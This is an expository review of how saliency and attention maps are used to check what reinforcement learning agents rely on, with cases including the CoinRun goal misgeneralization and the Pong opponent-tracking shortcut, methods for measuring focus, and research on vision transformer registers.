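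A heat map from an ordinary level would probably not have revealed this, because the coin and the wall appear together and a bright area at the end of the level fits either goal. Even a map that separates them can mislead. Hilton and colleagues give an example in which the critic's estimate should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both give the same estimate in training but produce different maps. Their own maps showed the coin as favourable to the agent, yet that agent also ran past the coin when it was moved.

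Langosco and colleagues made gradient maps of their critic, and the end wall was at least as bright as the coin in both the training levels and the altered ones. This hinted that the critic relied on the wall, but the researchers point out that the maps alone couldn't rule out that the coin also mattered somewhat.

In 950 images from different stages of levels, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the critic's value estimate, which was highest at the end of the level. The researchers then changed the game so that the agent could pass through the end wall. If the policy's goal were to reach the wall, the agent should have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases, it went through and kept moving right.

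The policy and the critic had therefore learned different things. A saliency map of the critic could not have shown this, and a map of the policy might not have either, because saliency maps mark places in the image and "move right" is an action.

The success rate with a moved coin can also mislead, because an agent can pick up many coins by accident if they lie on its way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the standard agent may simply have been better at avoiding hazards.

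More varied training largely removes the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that repeats the experiment, reports that agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them wherever they appeared. So the agents could recognise the coin, but the standard levels gave them no reason to distinguish it from the end of the level.

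### Following the opponent in Pong

In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent follows the ball with a slight delay. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 99.6% between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. An agent can therefore position its own paddle by watching the opponent instead of the ball.

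The researchers found this shortcut in agents that choose actions with a decision tree, using readable quantities such as the distance between two objects. The tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, both the tree-based agents and ordinary image-based agents fell to the level of random play. Tree-based agents trained without the opponent's position played well whether or not the opponent was visible, so the ball alone provides enough information.

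Heat maps of the image-based agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which raised no suspicion because a good player might watch all three. The important region, the opponent's paddle, was bright in the maps, but nothing in them indicated that the agents were using it in place of the ball.

Although Delfosse and colleagues tested other agents, their experiments also make it more plausible that the Pong agent of Greydanus and colleagues had overfitted to its opponent. However, the experiments suggest a dependence on the opponent's paddle, which the earlier saliency map did not highlight.

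Hiding the opponent makes the screen unfamiliar, which could itself explain part of the collapse. A better test keeps the opponent visible but stops it from moving after it returns the ball, so its position no longer tracks the ball. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues ran this test on agents with four kinds of input in *Balancing Abstraction and Spatial Relationships for Robust Reinforcement Learning*. Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21.

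| Agent's input | Ordinary opponent | Opponent that stops |
|---|---|---|
| Full image | 15.4 | −10.2 |
| Image with everything except the objects blacked out | 17.2 | 8.6 |
| The same, with objects drawn as plain blocks | 18.6 | 7.2 |
| List of the objects' positions and other properties | 18.2 | −17.6 |

The agent given the list of objects had the lowest score, even though it receives no background that could distract it. Ignoring the background doesn't protect an agent that depends on the wrong object. The two masked versions did much better but still lost at least half their score, and their results varied widely between runs.

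### Tests since 2025

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to many more games. Its collection, HackAtari, contains more than 224 variations of over 33 Atari games, most of them meant to be no harder than the originals. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the cars stand still. The researchers tested agents on about 30 variations of 17 games, and every type of agent scored lower overall than in the original games. They also recruited 128 people to play 15 games and one variation of each, and report that people could maintain their performance in many of the variations.

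Because the modified games are easier, a lower score can't be explained by a harder task. But it still doesn't identify what the agent was relying on. Stopping the cars, for instance, changes both their positions and their motion. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues argue that altering the environment is the only way to expose such shortcuts explicitly, which seems too strong because the decision tree had already exposed the one in Pong. For an ordinary network, which has no readable tree, changing the game is much more informative than a map that highlights all the right objects.

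Beylier and colleagues designed their method partly because the survey had found that few claims had been tested. They compute saliency on the same set of frames throughout training, so any change in saliency must come from the network's weights. They also repeat their main results with several saliency methods and test the agents' behaviour.

A more fundamental difficulty is that nobody knows how a trained agent really works, so there is nothing to check a map against. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that Greydanus and colleagues could confirm their map in the hint-pixel test only because they had inserted the hint pixels themselves. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console in software that supports gradients and reproduced all 64 supported games exactly. Every step from joystick to screen is known, so researchers can compare a gradient map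 of the console with what really produced each pixel. So far, Maier and colleagues have demonstrated this comparison for the path from joystick to screen. It can expose a faulty saliency method, but a method that works on the console could still fail on a trained agent.

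## Can focus be measured, and does the measure predict performance?

Researchers can measure where a map is bright instead of judging it by eye, even without a correct map to compare it with. This is fairly easy in a simulated task because the simulator can label every pixel as robot, floor or background.

### Mass and area

Write M(i, j) for the mean absolute activation at each position, before any softmax or rescaling. Two numbers then describe how strongly the map favours the task objects:

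mass share = (sum of M over the task objects) / (sum of M over the whole map)

focus ratio = mass share / share of the image that the task objects cover

A robot that covers 8% of the frame and holds 40% of the map's mass has a focus ratio of 5, so its cells respond on average five times as strongly as the map's average cell. A ratio of 1 means that the robot's share of the mass equals its share of the frame. Dividing by area is necessary because large regions collect mass through their size. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024), which calculates how much of an agent's mask falls on each object, instead sets below-average values to zero so that a large area such as the sky doesn't get a high score for its size.

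The other 60% of the mass still matters because the next layer adds up contributions from every position. Each background cell in this example has only about an eighth of a robot cell's activation, but there are many more background cells. A ball that covers 0.5% of the frame and holds 2.5% of the mass also has a ratio of 5, even though 97.5% of the mass is elsewhere. It is therefore better to report the mass share together with the ratio.

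The ratio should come from the raw map because a softmax makes it depend on the overall size of the activations. Take a grid of 100 cells, 8 of them on the robot:

| Activations | Robot cell | Background cell | Ratio, raw map | Ratio after softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.15 | 0.15 | 5 | 2.4 |
| Four times as large | 4.6 | 0.6 | 5 | 10.3 |

Rescaling a single channel still changes the raw ratio, so the ratio measures response, like the map it comes from. Replacing M with the absolute value of activation × gradient gives a similar ratio that measures dependence.

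If the agent reads three stacked frames, the object mask should include the robot's position in all three. Each cell in the Walker Walk map covers 15 by 15 pixels, so many cells along the robot's outline also cover some floor. Counting these cells separately shows how much the result depends on them.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a task object. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) scores heat maps on images with known objects, once for the object that a question asks about and once for all the objects in the image. For the walker, people could reasonably disagree about whether the floor under its feet counts.

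Other measures can rank the same maps differently. On 300 video clips with boxes around the hands and objects, *READ* (2026) found that one method's maps more often had their highest value inside a box, while another's had a larger fraction of their total value there. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) notes that a few extreme pixels can dominate a sum, so it instead counts how many of the n highest-ranked pixels lie inside a box of n pixels.

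### Comparison with random weights

A ratio of 5 means little without a comparison, because an untrained encoder may also score highly, as the bright bricks in the Breakout example suggest. If 20 encoders with different random weights average 4.5, training explains very little of the trained encoder's 5.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this comparison into a general test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, one layer or block after another, starting from the output, and compared the new heat map with the original at each step. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients at each ReLU, did not change even after all the learned weights had been replaced.

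They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits in these networks. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. Judging the maps by eye was unreliable, because with some methods the outline of a bird stayed recognisable after several blocks had random weights, even though the signs of the map's values no longer had any relation to those in the original map.

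Randomising the layers after the one that produces a spatial attention map cannot change the map, because the map doesn't use their weights. It stays exactly the same even though the agent's actions no longer make sense. Only randomising the convolutional layers can show how much of the map's pattern comes from training.

### Disputes about the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the outcome depends on the task. If an image contains only a digit, a trained network and a random one may both highlight the digit, and both maps may be right. They therefore combined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, into images whose label depended on only one of the two. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the relevant one for the trained network, so it passed the test it had failed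 before.

Walker Walk has the same weakness as the single digit, because the picture contains one robot in the middle and little else. Adding the second, uncontrolled robot suggested earlier would make this comparison more informative too.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised a different objection in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The randomisation test gives better scores to maps that change more, and pure noise changes completely every time. They proved that uncorrelated noise gets close to the best possible score under SSIM, a common measure of image similarity. In their experiments, guided backpropagation did badly in the randomisation test but clearly beat several gradient methods when they blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the output.

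They also argue that maps should keep some of their structure when only the later layers are random. If the early layers' activations stay the same when a pixel changes, no later layer can use that pixel, whatever its weights are. This partly defends activation maps, but a low activation isn't enough to show that the activations would stay the same, as the empty path in the obstacle example showed.

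The choice of similarity measure also matters. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a smooth map still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original after all the weights were randomized, but the overlap between the top 10% of patches was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Spatial attention maps are also non-negative and often smooth, so cosine similarity could easily make a random encoder look like a trained one. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compares pixel rankings instead, and leaves out SSIM because of objections by Binder and colleagues.

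### Seeds, frames and altered scenes

Measuring focus requires several training runs. It also requires many frames, because focus can vary within an episode. In *SegDAC* (2025), an agent controlling a simulated robot attends to the arm and the object at first, then shifts its attention towards the goal after grasping the object. Measuring only at the start would suggest that the agent ignores the goal.

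All agents should be measured on the same frames. An agent that falls over sees mostly frames of a fallen robot, so a ratio computed on its own frames would reflect both what it sees and how it responds. Frames from one episode also resemble each other, so 500 of them give much less information than 500 independent observations.

Finally, the ratio should be measured in altered scenes. Grigsby and Qi's method of rendering one state with many floors provides suitable images. If the ratio is 5 on the checkerboard and 2 on gravel, the encoder's response to the scenery has grown relative to its response to the robot.

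### Agents and human gaze

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, compared agents' attention with human attention instead of object masks. They trained 540 agents on six Atari games and made blur maps with the method of Greydanus and colleagues. For human attention, they used the predictions of a network trained on eye-tracking data from expert players. These predictions had a correlation of 0.562 with real gaze.

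The blur maps were consistent between training runs. Maps from five agents trained with different random seeds had an average correlation of 0.924 on the same images. Activation maps could vary more, because two agents can behave alike and still have differently scaled channels.

On 100 frames per game, the correlation between agents' attention maps and human gaze rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 after it. Similarity to human gaze also rose with the game score during training, with an average correlation of 0.813. This high correlation is partly expected, because almost anything that improves steadily during training will correlate with the score. Similarity to a map of moving objects, for instance, had a correlation of 0.404 with the score. Comparing finished agents from different algorithms avoids this problem, and the correlation between gaze similarity and score was still 0.631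 in that comparison, averaged over five games.

Guo and colleagues also varied the discount factor, which sets how much an agent values later rewards. Agents with a factor of 0.9 had the maps most similar to human gaze and the best average performance across the games. In Seaquest, they scored 15% more than agents with the usual 0.99. They focused on an approaching enemy, while agents with higher factors also attended to the oxygen bar. The discount factor affects learning in other ways, so the better focus may not have caused the better score.

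Guo and colleagues compared agents' attention maps with human gaze in frames from just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps were less like human gaze in these frames than in ordinary ones, which suggests that the agents missed something important. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, however, the maps were more like human gaze before a lost life. In one Ms. Pac-Man frame, the agent's map highlighted the ghost but the agent ran into it anyway, so good focus evidently doesn't guarantee a good decision.

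Human gaze isn't a correct answer either. People can keep an object in mind without looking at it. Guo and colleagues therefore also used a measure that mainly penalises an agent for missing what people look at:

difference = Σ Q · log(Q / P)

Here Q is the human map and P is the agent's, and each sums to one. A position where Q is zero adds nothing, whatever P is. But because P sums to one, any attention the agent gives to those positions leaves less for the places where people look.

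### Bricks, balls and road markings

Beylier and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to measure the share of saliency on each object in Breakout, and compared it with the agents' robustness. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms. By the end of training, about 60% of the saliency of the DQN and QR-DQN agents was on the bricks, compared with about 20% for the A2C and PPO agents. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents kept theirs. Changing the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

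This is good evidence that a measure of focus can indicate which change will hurt an agent. But a single focus ratio could mislead. Bricks are task objects in Breakout, so a ratio that counted them along with the ball and paddle could have made the fragile agents look well focused.

The comparison is limited because the 40 agents fall into two groups that differ in more than their attention to bricks. DQN and QR-DQN are closely related algorithms, and both learn from stored past experience. A stricter test would be to check whether the DQN agents with the most saliency on the bricks also lost the most reward.

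Beylier and colleagues gave agents 100 trials in a version of Pong with two balls, where the agent could reach only one. The agents mostly went for the ball that had received more saliency. Agents trained with a second ball that earned no reward still gave it some attention and sometimes played it.

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that drives a simulated car. They marked the right edge line and the dashed centre line by hand as the relevant features, and defined two measures for a mask:

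feature overlap = marked features inside the mask / all marked features

background removal = background outside the mask / all background

They then trained several masks for the same agent, with different penalties on mask size, and let the agent drive using only the masked image. The table shows how much of the variation in return each measure explains (R²) on four roads.

| Measure | Empty | Corner | U-turn | Zigzag |
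|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background removal | 0.086 | 0.081 | 0.006 | 0.017 |
| Feature overlap | 0.525 | 0.550 | 0.367 | 0.271 |
| Product of the two | 0.655 | 0.699 | 0.760 | 0.504 |

Background removal alone predicts almost nothing about performance, which makes sense because a mask that hides the whole image removes all the background but also the features the agent needs. Similarly, a dark background in an attention map doesn't show that the agent is focused unless the relevant features are also bright.

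This experiment used the same agent every time and changed only how its input was masked, so it tests how well each mask preserves what the agent needs, not whether more focused agents drive better. Shi and colleagues also compared agents trained with three algorithms. The best agent removed the most background, but three agents are too few to establish a relation between focus and performance.

### Vision transformers

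The largest comparison of focus and robustness in robot tasks tested vision transformers, a different kind of image encoder. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Every layer has built-in attention, which mixes information across the tokens. An extra token, called the class token, usually summarizes the whole image.

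Either the length of each patch's final token or the attention weights that the class token gives to the patches can stand in for the activation map. The length pools a token's numbers much as a spatial attention map pools channels. Both measures have a wider receptive field than a small convolutional encoder. After the first attention layer, every token can contain information from anywhere in the image, so a patch may be bright because of something far away.

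Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, compared 15 encoders, ten of them vision transformers. They froze each encoder and trained policies on top of it to imitate demonstrations of ten simulated tasks, such as opening a microwave or hammering a nail. They trained 60 policies per encoder, using three seeds and two camera angles for each task, and tested them with new lighting, new textures and added objects.

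To measure focus, they averaged the class token's attention weights in the last layer, turned them into an outline and compared this with the true outline of an object:

Jaccard index = area in both outlines / area in at least one

If two outlines each cover 100 pixels and share 50, the index is 50/150, or 0.33. The index correlated strongly and positively with success in the altered scenes. Accuracy at classifying photographs predicted that success poorly for these encoders. Success in the unaltered scene could also mislead, as one encoder's success rate fell from 39.86% there to 6.63% in the altered scenes. The transformers with the highest index also continued to outperform the others as the number of distracting objects grew.

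Burns and colleagues then chose two encoders to test on a real robot that had to pick up a screwdriver. The encoder with the high index succeeded in four of ten trials, and the other succeeded in none. If the encoders were equally good, there would be about a 4% chance that all four successes came from the first one, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

This is the best evidence that a measure of focus can predict robustness, but it is about encoders, not the policies that use them. Burns and colleagues calculated the index on ordinary photographs, without any robot or policy, so it can't distinguish between two policies that share an encoder, such as those that Tsagkas and colleagues trained with and without an extra attention layer. The ten transformers also differed in their training. Several of the robust ones had learned from images with strong random changes of colour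 and blur, which could have improved both the outlines and the robustness. The study offers no comparable measure for the convolutional encoders, which have no such attention weights.

### Bright patches in empty places

Large vision transformers can produce strong activations in parts of an image that contain little detail. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that about 2% of the tokens in DINOv2, a widely used encoder, had a norm (vector length) roughly ten times that of the others. These tokens were mostly in uniform background areas, on patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

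These tokens can badly distort a focus ratio. If 2 patches in 100 have a length of 10 and the others have a length of 1, those 2 hold 17% of the mass, or 67% if the lengths are squared.

The network seems to attend to empty patches because it reuses them to store information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues trained simple models to read information from single tokens. The models identified a patch's position 23% of the time from a long token, compared with 42% from an ordinary one. But long tokens were much better for recognising what the whole image showed. In a test on types of aircraft, accuracy was 79% with a long token and 17% with an ordinary one. A bright patch of sky in an attention map may therefore hold information about an aeroplane elsewhere in the image.

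To fix this, they added a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch, and the long patch tokens disappeared. The table shows how the registers affected two results: the performance of a method that finds objects from an encoder's features, tested on a standard set of photographs, and classification accuracy on ImageNet.

| Encoder | Object finding, without → with registers | Classification, without → with registers |
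|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 11.7 → 27.1 | 84.7% → 84.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 38.8 → 37.1 | 78.2% → 78.1% |
| DINOv2 | 35.3 → 55.4 | 84.3% → 84.8% |

For DeiT-III, the score for finding objects more than doubled while classification accuracy stayed the same. So how clearly an encoder's features pick out objects can change a lot while its performance on its main task stays the same.

Later work made registers easier to adopt. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) adds them to an already trained network at test time and finds that using more than one makes almost no difference. *ViT-5* (2026), a transformer design, includes four registers by default. For encoders without registers, a histogram of the lengths of the token vectors quickly shows whether a few patches dominate the map.

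### A direct test of prediction

None of these studies relates plain spatial attention maps to an agent's robustness. Guo, Beylier, Shi and their colleagues used maps or masks that take the agent's output into account, and Burns and colleagues used attention weights. None of their policies followed language instructions. A useful test for robot policies that do, such as WorldGuide's, would be whether those with less attention on clutter succeed more often when the clutter changes.

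For Walker Walk, the test could start with agents that earn similar returns in the standard scene but differ in training method and random seed. Researchers would calculate each agent's focus ratio on a fixed set of frames and record the predicted order of robustness before running the agents on new floors. The ratio should predict robustness better than the return in the standard scene. It should also work among agents trained by the same method, because otherwise it may only be identifying the agents trained with colour jitter, which is easier to check in the training settings.

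The number of agents matters more than the number of frames. Researchers would need about 20 agents to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.6 at the usual 5% significance level, and about 85 agents for a correlation of 0.3.
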